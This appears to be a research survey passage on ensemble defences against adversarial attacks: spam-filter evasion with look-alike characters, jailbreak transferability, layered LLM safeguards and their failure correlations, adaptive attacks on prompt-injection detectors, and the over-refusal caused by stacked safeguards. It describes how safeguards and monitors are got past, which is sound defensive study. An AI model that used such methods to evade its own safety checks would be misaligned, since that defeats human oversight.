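The best single checker was a support vector machine, the only one of the ten models that isn't a neural network. It was also part of the three-model ensemble, where the other two models together added only one percentage point. Most of the protection came from using a model unlike the one the attacker had targeted. Two other ensembles beat their best single models by two and four points.

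On CIFAR-10, using only the denoisers and flagging an image whenever the target network labelled its two denoised versions differently handled 74% of attacks and flagged 6.6% of ordinary images. The full system, which adds more classifiers, handled 94% of attacks and flagged only 0.02% of ordinary images. Because the denoisers are imperfect, disagreement between the two labels is a fairly noisy sign of an attack, and the additional classifiers resolved most of these disagreements correctly.

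*Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception* (Wei and Liu, 2020) describes XEnsemble, which replaces the trained denoisers with standard image operations, such as slight rotation and smoothing. Several classifiers label each version of the image, and XEnsemble flags the image if too few of them agree. Wei and Liu report a "defense success rate" that counts both correct labels and flags. This measure favours the ensemble because a single classifier can't flag anything. The next table shows correct labels and flags separately, averaged over all the attacks on each dataset. ImageNet is a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

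| System | CIFAR-10: correct | CIFAR-10: flagged | ImageNet: correct | ImageNet: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single checker | 68.2% | – | 88.9% | – |
| Best team | 81.7% | 5.4% | 83.2% | 11.1% |
| Best team with cleaning | 87.4% | 9.7% | 84.3% | 13.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the ensemble labelled many more attacked images correctly than its best member did. On ImageNet, it labelled fewer correctly, and its success rate was higher only because flagged attacks counted as successes. It also flagged 13.5% of ordinary ImageNet images, or 17.5% with cleaning. A service that needs a label for every image would have done better on ImageNet with the best member alone.

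Every model has to label every version, so the number of predictions grows quickly. With three cleaned versions and three checkers, XEnsemble makes nine predictions per image in addition to the target model's own. Wei and Liu suggest that the approach should also work for text, but they tested it only on images.

### Comparing probabilities instead of counting votes

A vote discards information about how confident each model was. SEPP, which stands for "similarity estimation of predicted probabilities", keeps it. Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues (2021), in *SEPP*, use five text classifiers and compare the target's prediction with those of the other four. If the target predicts class $c$ with probability $p^c$, and classifier $i$ gives the same class the probability $p_i^c$, SEPP computes the gap

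$$\lvert p^c - p_i^c\rvert$$

for each of the other classifiers. It also counts how many of them predict a different class. A small neural network takes the gaps and the count and decides whether the target is wrong. If so, SEPP replaces the target's prediction with the average of the others.

One example is a negative review of the film *Caddyshack II*. The attack changes "script" to "hand" and "ace" to "genius", and the target, a simple convolutional network (CNN), switches to "positive". The other models barely react:

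| Classifier | Probability of "positive", original | Probability of "positive", attacked | Gap, original | Gap, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN (target) | 0.13 | 0.68 | – | – |
| BiLSTM | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| BERT | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| RoBERTa | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| XLNet | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.35 |

The other four models still predict "negative" for the attacked review. Their average probability for "positive" is 0.22, so SEPP restores the correct label.

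The same pattern appears when the target model misclassifies an unaltered review. SEPP can therefore correct ordinary mistakes too, but a large gap doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the text.

SEPP also has to know which classifier the attacker targeted. A second network guesses this from the gaps, using attacked texts as training data. The results depend heavily on whether that data included attacks on the right target. The table gives accuracy in percent when PWWS attacked the CNN:

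| System | IMDb, honest | IMDb, attacked | AG News, honest | AG News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN alone | 88.9 | 22.9 | 91.7 | 62.6 |
| Average of five models' probabilities | 95.0 | 92.6 | 94.7 | 94.3 |
| Majority vote of five models | 96.0 | 90.6 | 96.3 | 93.0 |
| SEPP, trained on attacks on the CNN | 96.6 | 94.0 | 96.5 | 95.7 |
| SEPP, trained on attacks on the BiLSTM | 96.3 | 90.9 | 94.1 | 89.9 |
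| SEPP with only the CNN and RoBERTa | 97.0 | 95.7 | 95.4 | 93.3 |

When SEPP had trained on attacks against the wrong model, it did worse on attacked texts than averaging the five models. Averaging needs no attacked texts, so it seems the safer choice for a service that can't predict which model an attacker will target.

SEPP also adds little to its best member on unattacked texts. On IMDb reviews, RoBERTa alone scored 96.5% and the full system scored 96.6%. On the attacked reviews, the CNN and RoBERTa together did better than all five models combined. Comparing SEPP with RoBERTa alone on the attacked texts would be more informative. A company that can run RoBERTa next to its CNN could use RoBERTa as its classifier instead, although attackers would then target RoBERTa.

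The members do much worse when the target is a strong model and the texts are short. Nguyen-Son and colleagues attacked BERT on SST-2 and used five other classifiers, three of them closely related to BERT, to correct its predictions. Under TextFooler, accuracy was 2.3% for BERT alone, 43.2% with a majority vote, 58.0% with averaging and 63.4% with SEPP. Almost all the percentages in this test are multiples of 1/88, so the test set probably had only 88 sentences. SEPP's lead over averaging would then be about five sentences under TextFooler and one under DeepWordBug.

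Checking for disagreement between models has a clear advantage over training a detector to recognize attacked text, because it still works when the word replacements are new. PWWS reuses its synonyms, and each replacement in the IMDb data appeared in more than 1,500 training texts on average. A version of RoBERTa trained to recognize attacked texts reached 95.0% accuracy, probably because it had memorized many of these replacements. When Nguyen-Son and colleagues allowed no replacement to appear twice, its accuracy fell to 50.0%, the same as guessing. In that test, SEPP reached 89.6%, and averaging the five models' outputs reached 89.1%. The test also had far fewer training texts, 1,682 instead of 26,531, which may explain part of RoBERTa's drop, although the other two methods worked with the same small set.

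### Several detectors behind one classifier

The members of an ensemble can also examine the same classifier in different ways. *TextShield* does this with four small recurrent networks, which read a list of scores in the order of the words. Each network receives a different measure of how important each word was to the classifier's prediction:

- The plain gradient is similar to the importance score in GPS, but it uses the probability of the predicted class instead of the loss.
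- Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive gradients, which support the prediction.
- Layerwise relevance propagation works backwards through the classifier and compares the input with a neutral one.
- Integrated gradients add up the gradients along a path from a blank word to the actual word.

A small network combines the four outputs to detect whether the text is adversarial. If so, TextShield finds the words with the highest plain-gradient scores and replaces each with its most common synonym, and the classifier labels the result.

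With BERT as the classifier, the detector's F1 was between 89.9 and 97.5 across three datasets and four word-level attacks. It was tested on each attack after training only on the other three. Its scores were 1.1 to 4.5 points higher than the published figures for WDR, the detector that removes one word at a time.

Removing any one of the four recurrent networks lowered TextShield's accuracy on attacked AG News texts by 2.5 to 8.9 points. Removing the plain gradient's network lowered it most, by about 7.5 points on average, compared with just under 5 for each of the others. The test always left three networks in place, so it doesn't measure how well the plain gradient would do alone. That would be useful to know because the plain gradient takes the least computation of the four measures.

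TextShield is one of the few detectors with results for sentence-level attacks. Its F1 against two of them was between 76.9 and 81.4, well below its results for word substitutions. WDR scored between 73.0 and 77.2. An attack that rewrites a sentence may not depend on a few unusually important words, and all four measures would then miss it for the same reason.

The detector takes about 60 milliseconds per run, compared with 20 to 30 for BERT itself. With the correction step, the whole process takes 80 to 90 milliseconds. False alarms can also lower accuracy, because TextShield rewrites every text it flags. On IMDb, it raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 28.0% to 86.5% but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92.3% to 88.3%. At those rates, it would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 6% of the reviews were attacks.

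### Voting on spam messages

The voting rule matters most when the ensemble is made up of spam filters. A spammer has to fool every filter if one vote is enough to block a message, but only one filter if blocking requires a unanimous vote.

Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, compare three voting rules for an ensemble of SMS spam filters. "Minority" voting blocks a message if at least one member calls it spam, "majority" voting requires more than half, and "consensus" requires all of them. Their dataset has 67,010 messages from 2012 to 2024. They tested the filters on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and used 300 spam messages for the attacks.

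Six of the attacks change visible text, for example by inserting a space or a letter into a common spam word. Two change only the encoding, one by inserting invisible characters and the other by swapping letters for look-alikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "a" for a Latin one. Salman and colleagues sent messages with these two encoding changes to an Android phone and an iPhone, and both changes survived delivery. They excluded a third change, control characters that reverse the order of the text, from their threat model because it did not survive.

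Existing filters were easy to fool. Mezo, the best of three commercial messaging apps, detected 89.6% of the 300 messages before the attack and 41.2% after the letters were swapped for look-alikes. Seven freely available models had very different weaknesses:

| Model | False positive rate | Spam detected: added spaces | Spam detected: invisible characters | Spam detected: look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
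| maria_distilbert | 0.5% | 65.8% | 91.3% | 31.9% |
| maria_roberta | 0.3% | 58.7% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| mrm8488_bert | 0.5% | 81.1% | 55.6% | 70.9% |
| ngadou_bert | 13.0% | 62.0% | 90.6% | 67.9% |
| satish860_sms | 0.6% | 51.0% | 88.3% | 36.0% |
| sureshs_distilbert | 0.3% | 58.4% | 80.6% | 27.6% |
| wesley_bert | 0.2% | 53.1% | 65.6% | 33.2% |

No single model is best against all three attacks. Under minority voting, an ensemble detects at least as much spam as its best member does against each attack, so all seven models together detect at least 81.1%, 91.3% and 70.9%. Majority voting doesn't guarantee this. On average, fewer than three of the seven models recognized a spam message with look-alike letters, and a majority requires four.

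The false positive rate under minority voting also has limits that hold however the members' errors overlap. If $f_i$ is the rate for member $i$,

$$\max_i f_i \;\le\; \text{FPR} \;\le\; \sum_i f_i.$$

For the seven models, this gives a false positive rate between 13.0% and 15.5%, nearly all of it due to ngadou_bert. Without that model, the rate would be at most 2.5%, and the guaranteed detection rates would stay the same because ngadou_bert isn't the best against any of the three attacks. A developer who uses minority voting should choose models mainly for their low false positive rates, and add one with a high rate only if it detects adversarial text that the others miss.

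The detection rates in the table should be read with some caution. On the full test set, maria_roberta detected 68.2% of spam, compared with 99.7% of the 300 messages before any attack. Random sampling can't explain such a large difference, so the 300 messages may not be typical of the rest.

Salman and colleagues also trained seven models. The best, a version of BERT, detected 98.9% of ordinary spam with a false positive rate of 0.3%, but it detected only 41.3% of spam written with look-alike letters. Training on attacked messages improved detection of similar attacks, but a large gap in detection remained for look-alike letters when the training didn't include them.

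The most robust system was an ensemble of their own models that included an adversarially trained one and used minority voting. It resisted known attacks well and new ones fairly well. However, the messages used for adversarial training came from the test set, so the results may be inflated if some of the 300 attacked messages were among them.

Salman and colleagues acknowledge that the ensembles with the highest recall also raise more false alarms. By the limits above, a minority vote of all seven of their own models, before adversarial training, would have a false positive rate between 2.9% and 6.4%, at least nine times that of BERT alone. The lower limit comes from one recurrent network. Without that network and the convolutional network, the rate would be at most 1.7%. But three of the remaining five models detected less than 20% of spam under every attack, so they would add little protection.

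For this reason, Salman and colleagues recommend different settings for different traffic. A filter for bank messages and one-time passcodes should keep false alarms low, because a blocked passcode can lock someone out of an account. Where most traffic is marketing, missed spam matters more and a service can accept more false alarms.

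## Whether the members of an ensemble fail together

Combining detectors only helps if they fail on different inputs. Suppose a service blocks a text when either of two detectors flags it. An attack then gets through only if both miss it. If the detectors miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of all attacks, the share that both miss is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two detectors' misses. It is 0 if one detector's misses say nothing about the other's, and 1 if the two always miss the same attacks. The formula is exact, because it only rearranges the definition of correlation. With $p_1 = p_2 = 0.1$ it gives:

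| Correlation | Attacks both detectors miss | Share of the first detector's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

When two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, a developer who assumes they fail independently expects both to miss one attack in 100. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both miss more than five in 100. The second detector still catches almost half of the attacks the first one misses, so it may be worth adding if it is cheap.

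Correlations between detectors' failures are hard to compare across pairs with different failure rates. If one detector misses 10% of attacks and the other misses 30%, at most 10% of attacks can get past both, and the correlation can't exceed 0.51. A correlation of 0.5 then means the second detector catches almost none of the attacks the first misses.

For false alarms, correlation is an advantage, because detectors that flag the same honest texts raise fewer false alarms between them.

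### Shared mistakes without an attacker

Language models share many errors even when nobody is attacking them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. (Weak members also drag down a vote in which every model counts equally.)

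At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. If each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time, so the figure would be weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the models collectively "know" the answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or base architecture, and when they are more accurate. Replacing the members of an ensemble with more accurate models may therefore reduce the benefit of combining them.

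### How attacks transfer between text models

An attack transfers if a text built to fool one model also fools another. The transfer rate is the second model's failure rate on texts that fooled the first, so multiplying this rate by the first model's failure rate gives the share of attacks that fool both.

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, measured how well adversarial texts transfer among 63 classifiers. They attacked each model, took 500 texts that had fooled it and ran them through the others. The table gives average transfer rates for PWWS attacks on AG News, and its diagonal compares models of the same type. The LSTM is a type of recurrent network.

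| Texts built against | Fool an LSTM | Fool a CNN | Fool a BERT-type model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| CNN | 34.3% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT-type model | 35.7% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

How often an attack fools both models depends on which one the attacker targets. About one in six successful attacks on a CNN also fools a BERT model that checks its predictions, compared with about one in three when the attacker targets BERT and a CNN does the checking. Yuan and colleagues found that BERT-type models spread their attention over more words, which makes it harder to change their predictions by altering a few.

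They also varied one design choice at a time. Whether a model reads text as characters, parts of words or whole words mattered most, followed by the network's architecture, then the word embeddings and the number of layers. The order was the same for both attacks and both datasets they tried. A developer who wants members that fail differently should therefore add a model that reads characters before adding a deeper version of one that reads words.

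In the original TextFooler results, attacks built against a CNN had almost no effect on BERT when the task was to classify IMDb reviews. BERT labelled 90.2% of the attacked reviews correctly, compared with 90.9% of unaltered ones, and an LSTM labelled 84.9% of the attacked reviews correctly. The BERT result is an argument for ensembles. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) misreports the 90.2% and 84.9% as the attacks' success rates and cites them as a weakness of ensembles. TextFooler's attacks transferred much better when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, attacks built against other models cut accuracy from 84–89% to 49–68%.

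TextFooler isn't designed to make its texts transfer, though. *SEP-Attack* (2026) describes an attack that is. It builds texts against four stand-in models, then tries up to ten versions on a fifth model. It fooled the fifth model on 58.8% to 99.5% of texts, depending on the model and dataset. On IMDb it succeeded at least 98.8% of the time, while TextFooler's texts, built on the same kind of stand-in models, fooled the fifth model 37% to 53% of the time. Against three language models used as classifiers (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5), the new attack succeeded on 32% to 73% of texts.

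These tests used one victim model at a time, so they don't show how often a single text fools several unfamiliar models at once, as an attacker would need to do to defeat a majority vote. Even so, they show that low transfer rates for older attacks are a poor reason to trust an ensemble.

Jailbreaks transfer too, and more reliably between models with similar internal representations. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models. They measured the similarity of two models by checking how often both models' hidden states placed the same prompts close together, using 10,000 harmless prompts. In every pair of very similar models, a prompt's strength against one model predicted its success against the other. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so dissimilarity does not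 guarantee protection. When they trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts, the two became more similar and transfer increased, which suggests that similarity is a cause of transfer.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, offer a more specific explanation of why jailbreaks that append gibberish to a request transfer between models. The difference between a model's average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts defines a "refusal direction". Suffixes transfer better when they push the hidden state further away from refusal. Transfer was again lopsided, with suffixes built against a model with stronger safety training working better on a weaker one than the other way round.

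### Seven safeguards around one model

Developers often stack several safeguards around a language model on the assumption that one will catch what another misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested this assumption on a stack of seven:

- a filter for text that the protected model finds improbable
- a filter for unusual tokens, which uses no model at all
- a guard model, which is a separate language model trained to classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe
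- two probes, which are simple classifiers that read the protected model's hidden states, one at a middle layer and one at an early layer
- a system prompt that encourages refusals
- perturbation voting, a version of SmoothLLM with four altered copies

They set the filters and probes to block 1% of a set of ordinary instructions. The protected model was Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model from 2023 with weak safety training. They chose a weak model because nobody can measure whether safeguards fail together if they hardly ever fail.

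The first attack was an automated search that recombined prepared sentences around each of 100 harmful requests. In the second, a language model rewrote the prompt after seeing the reply. Both attacks knew which safeguard they faced. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran each attack three times per safeguard:

| Safeguard | Success rate, first attack | Success rate, second attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
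| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% |
| Filter for unusual tokens | 74% | 24% |
| Probe, middle layer | 73% | 21% |
| Probe, early layer | 75% | 21% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Perturbation voting | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection against the first attack. Perturbation voting helped a little, and the other five safeguards made no measurable difference. The second attack succeeded less often against the undefended model, as expected given that it tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts, but it got past the guard model six times as often as the first attack did.

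Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of the second attack's attempts still failed against the guard. But 78% failed with no safeguard at all, so the guard made little difference against this attack. The comparison may be unfair to the guard, because searches against a safeguard started from prompts that the search against the undefended model had already found. The refusal prompt was useless against the first attack but was the best safeguard against the second, so a developer who had tested only one attack would have kept the wrong member of the ensemble.

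### Three ways to ask whether safeguards fail together

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse. The first, shared vulnerability, is whether the same harmful requests get past two safeguards when the attacker tailors a prompt to each safeguard. The second, shared failure on one input, is whether two safeguards miss the same prompt. The formula for two detectors uses this second quantity. The third is the failure rate of the whole stack when someone attacks it as a unit.

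To measure shared vulnerability, they recorded which of the 100 requests got past each safeguard and correlated the lists. For the 15 pairs without the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, and that alone can produce a high correlation, so these results don't necessarily show that the safeguards have common blind spots.

Suppose half of the requests are easy and half are hard, and any attack has a 90% chance of success on each easy request and a 10% chance on each hard one. Two attacks that are independent on each request then each succeed 50% of the time overall. Both succeed on $(0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 41\%$ of requests, a correlation of 0.64, whereas both would succeed on only 25% if they were also independent overall.

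For this reason, Alotaibi and Ahmed also correlated repeated runs of the attack on the undefended model, which gave an average correlation of 0.620. Five of the 15 pairs of safeguards exceeded this baseline, by at most 0.026. None clearly exceeded it, since the three estimates behind the baseline ranged from 0.564 to 0.658 and the typical 95% interval for a pair was 0.343 wide. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

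The six pairs that included the guard model had correlations between 0.014 and 0.110. These low values aren't good evidence of diversity, because the guard model blocks almost everything and so has too few failures to correlate with those of other models. The second attack led to the same conclusion, with a lower baseline of 0.296 and one pair exceeding it by 0.030.

Ten of the 15 pairs combine two safeguards that left the first attack's success rate unchanged. Attacking such a pair is much like attacking the undefended model twice, which is how Alotaibi and Ahmed obtained the baseline, so the results for these pairs could hardly have been different. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether safeguards that work would fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that their method is informative only where the defences are weak.

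Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 prompts from the searches and tested every safeguard on all of them. The filter for improbable text and the early probe blocked none, so their failures had a correlation of exactly 1 with each other and with those of a system with no safeguard. The guard model blocked 786.

A high block rate can be just as misleading. In a second experiment on Llama 2, which has stronger safety training, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but nearly all of them would have failed without the probe. The probe's failures still had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the undefended model.

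### What the whole stack does

The full stack of seven safeguards let through 2.3% of the first attack's attempts, compared with 3.0% for the guard model alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the other six safeguards failed independently, multiplying their failure rates would give an attack success rate of 14%. When each was tested separately, 47% of requests got past all six. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the six together, 57.3% got through. The best of the six alone let through 64.7%, so adding the other five lowered the success rate by about seven percentage points.

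They also attacked four pairs as units, and none did better than its stronger member. In each case the separate tests had predicted a success rate seven to nine points too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute such gaps to interactions between safeguards, but the randomness of the attack is enough to explain the ones for pairs. Two runs against the undefended model, each with a success rate of 0.74 and with a correlation of 0.62 between them, both succeed on

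$$0.74^2 + 0.62 \times 0.74 \times 0.26 = 0.67$$

of the requests. Separate tests of two safeguards that did nothing would therefore predict 67%, although a stack of the two would let 74% through. The actual predictions for the three pairs without perturbation voting were between 65% and 67%. Requiring the attacker to be lucky twice makes any stack look better on paper than it is.

The safeguards do interact in causing false refusals. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave the stack 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones. When the safeguards were tested separately, at least one led to a refusal on 60% of the prompts. The figure would have been 81% if the refusals had been independent, so overlap between the safeguards seemed to reduce false refusals. But with all the safeguards running together, the model refused 83%, including 23 prompts that it had not refused with any single safeguard.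 This test involved no attack, and the result was the same in all three repeats. The extra refusals probably occur because the refusal prompt and perturbation voting both change the model's input, and the two changes together cause refusals that neither causes alone.

The stack refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts from another test of excessive caution. Without any safeguards, Vicuna refused 16% of them. Llama 2 with all seven safeguards blocked all 300 attacks, but it also refused every harmless prompt in both sets.

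### A probe and a classifier

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reports a more successful combination. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, combined a probe with an external classifier to detect jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe reads the hidden states of the protected model at every layer. The classifier is a separate, smaller language model that reads the conversation. A weighted average combines their logits:

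$$z = \alpha z_1 + (1-\alpha) z_2.$$

One test compared two pairs of detectors: a probe with an external classifier, and the same classifier with another about a third its size. It used about 7,000 exchanges from people whom Anthropic had asked to break earlier safeguards, with every system set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations. The probe and the larger classifier together missed the fewest attacks, far fewer than either alone. Adding the smaller classifier to the larger one helped only modestly. The larger classifier's scores also had a lower rank correlation with the probe's scores than with the smaller classifier's.

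This fits the theory that members with different weaknesses make a better ensemble, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect. The probe was also better than the smaller classifier on its own, so its ensemble might have done better even if the scores in both pairs had been equally correlated. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weight $\alpha$ for each pair on the test data, which makes both ensembles look better than they are, though equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the larger classifier. The attacks were static, meaning that nobody had designed them to defeat this combination.

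A probe of this kind takes almost no extra compute because the protected model has already computed the hidden states. Anthropic's production system uses it to screen every exchange and runs the classifier only when the probe's score is high enough, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic. The system therefore uses about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a single large classifier on everything. This design also gives the probe more influence than it would have in a simple average, because if an attack keeps the probe's score low, the classifier never runs, however different its weaknesses are from the probe's.

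The system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested had a far higher refusal rate, but their harmless prompts were much more likely to look suspicious than ordinary traffic.

People paid to find jailbreaks then made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. An earlier system that used two external classifiers had five such vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 on average, so this result is no evidence that adding the probe made the system harder to break. The evidence that the new system uses less compute is much stronger than the evidence that it is more robust.

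### Combining weak defences

An attacker who knows about an ensemble can search directly for an input that fools every member at once, rather than relying on an attack on one member to transfer to the rest. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) did this with images in *Adversarial Example Defenses* and defeated all three combined defences they tested.

Warren He and colleagues combined three detectors that other researchers had proposed separately, and flagged an image if any of the three did. The first detector learned to recognize attacked images from their pixels, the second from the classifier's inner layers, and the third measured how unusual the final hidden state was. They tested the combination on CIFAR-10 photographs. Fooling the unprotected classifier took an average change of 0.11, measured as the distance between the pixel values of the original and altered images. Fooling the classifier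 and all three detectors took 0.18, which was still too small to see.

The other two defences were little better. On handwritten digits, fooling feature squeezing that combined colour reduction with smoothing took 23% more change to the image than fooling colour reduction alone. Fooling an ensemble of classifiers that specialized in different groups of digits took 81% more change than fooling a single classifier. Even so, He and colleagues found a successful attack for every image they tried.

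They suggest that transfer between detectors made the attacker's job easier, and measured it for the three detectors:

| Images built against | Fool the pixel detector | Fool the inner-layer detector | Fool the hidden-state detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Hidden-state detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The hidden-state detector added little to the other two, since it missed more than 90% of the images built against either of them. But transfer can't be the whole explanation, because the pixel and inner-layer detectors each caught about half of the images built against the other, and a slightly larger change still fooled the ensemble. Even when transfer is low, meaning that many of the images that fool one detector don't fool the other, images that fool both may still be easy to find.

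An attacker can alter text less freely than images, because a reader may notice every changed word. An ensemble of text detectors could therefore withstand attacks better than these image defences did, but the results from He and colleagues are a good reason to test that by attacking the whole ensemble before assuming it.

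## How the defences fare against attackers who know about them

Most of the detection rates so far come from static attacks, which ignore the defence. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the attacked texts in such a test, and a company concludes that it will stop 90% of the attacks on its service. The conclusion needs three assumptions:

1. The attacks in the test resemble those the service receives today.
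2. Attackers will keep sending the same kind of text once the detector is running.
3. Attackers give up when the detector flags their text.

Tuck and Verma trained GPS on one attack and tested it on others, and it usually still worked. But nobody had designed those attacks to evade GPS, so the test can't show how well it would work against attackers who adapted to it.

Even simple retrying makes a detector much less effective. If each new version of a message has an independent 10% chance of getting past the detector, the chance that at least one of $n$ versions gets through is $1-0.9^n$, which is 65% for ten versions and 90% for 22. An attacker who learns from the failures will usually need fewer attempts.

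Results on static attacks therefore give only an upper limit on a detector's performance. A detector that misses 10% of static attacks could miss anywhere from 10% to 100% once attackers adapt to it.

Some attackers don't adapt to a defence. A bulk spammer may not bother to rewrite a message, and people who never find out that a filter blocked them have little to learn from. But *Enhancing Model Robustness by Incorporating Adversarial Knowledge into Semantic Representation* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2021) describes a fierce arms race on Chinese social media and shopping sites, where users disguise banned words with characters that look or sound alike.

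### The record of image defences

Image researchers ran into this problem years ago. Many attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient of the classifier's loss. Some defences obfuscate the gradient, making it useless to the attacker, but leave the classifier just as easy to fool. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences presented at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, as resistant to attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks cut accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of those seven and to 55% for the other.

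The remaining two defences used adversarial training. Under attack, one kept 47% accuracy, which was consistent with the claims made for it, and the other kept 15%.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack failed because its search was poor. One sign is that an attacker who can see the model's parameters does worse than one who can't. Attacks on the text defence MaskPure may have failed for a similar reason, because hiding the margin of its vote was enough to raise its accuracy under attack.

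By 2020, developers were testing nearly all new image defences against attackers who knew about them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, using well-known techniques. Most of the thirteen added no robustness. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that such tests can't be automated, because each defence needs an attack tuned to it.

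The thirteen defences included ensembles, a method that cleans images, and detectors. One detector, which Roth and colleagues published in 2019, uses the classifier's logits. Mosca and colleagues cite it among the work whose approach they adapted to text in WDR. Its failure on images is a good reason to test WDR against attackers who know about it, though it doesn't prove that WDR would fail.

### Defences around language models

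In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using automated searches tuned to each defence. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For one model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% under static attacks to 96%.

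Four of the twelve defences were detectors, and three of those were classifiers based on BERT, much like the models in most text experiments. The automated search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth. It could see each detector's confidence score, which a service might hide. However, Nasr and colleagues also held a competition in which over 500 participants found successful attacks in every case, even with limited feedback. In a selected subset of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded in all of them, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

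Another defence, MELON, is a small ensemble that runs the model twice with different instructions and compares the actions it takes. The search succeeded 76% of the time without explicit knowledge of how MELON works, and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Access to the defended system was therefore enough for most attacks to succeed, but testing only attackers without that knowledge would have overstated MELON's robustness.

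Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either, just as it hadn't with images. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared how often pairs of safeguards failed together with how often two runs of the same attack both succeeded on the undefended model. No pair had a clearly higher rate, but the comparison used separate attacks on each safeguard, so it can't show how well several safeguards used together would resist an attack.

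Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker with a lot of computing power could break these defences. They acknowledge that detectors are still useful against unsophisticated attackers. Some systems also resist attackers who adapt much better. Paid testers, for example, found only one serious vulnerability in Anthropic's combination of a probe and a classifier.

### Text defences with and without an aware attacker

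The RSV paper has one of the few direct comparisons for text classifiers. Wang and colleagues ran five synonym attacks on AG News, first against a convolutional network alone and then against the network and the defence together. The table gives accuracy in percent. GA, PSO and HLA search for synonyms differently from TextFooler and PWWS.

| Attack | No defence | FGWS, static | FGWS, aware | RSV, static | RSV, aware |
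|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 43.6 | 76.2 | 48.3 | 84.1 | 83.3 |
| PWWS | 37.1 | 75.8 | 45.4 | 85.1 | 81.4 |
| PSO | 36.4 | 76.2 | 42.7 | 86.8 | 84.8 |
| TextFooler | 24.8 | 77.5 | 50.7 | 86.0 | 85.0 |
| HLA | 41.9 | 80.0 | 50.9 | 88.1 | 89.4 |

(The paper gives the undefended accuracy under TextFooler as 24.8% in one place and 34.8% in another. The lower figure matches its reported average.)

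On average, FGWS raised accuracy by about 40 points against static attacks but by only 11 against attackers who knew about it. It relies on attackers choosing rare words, which they don't have to do. RSV lost only about one point on average.

The result for FGWS is much more conclusive than the result for RSV, because one successful attack shows that a defence fails, while a failed attack may just be weak. The five attacks could query RSV, but Wang and colleagues don't describe any changes to help them cope with its randomness. HLA did 1.3 points worse with access to RSV than without it. That difference could be chance, but an attacker who gains access should not do worse.

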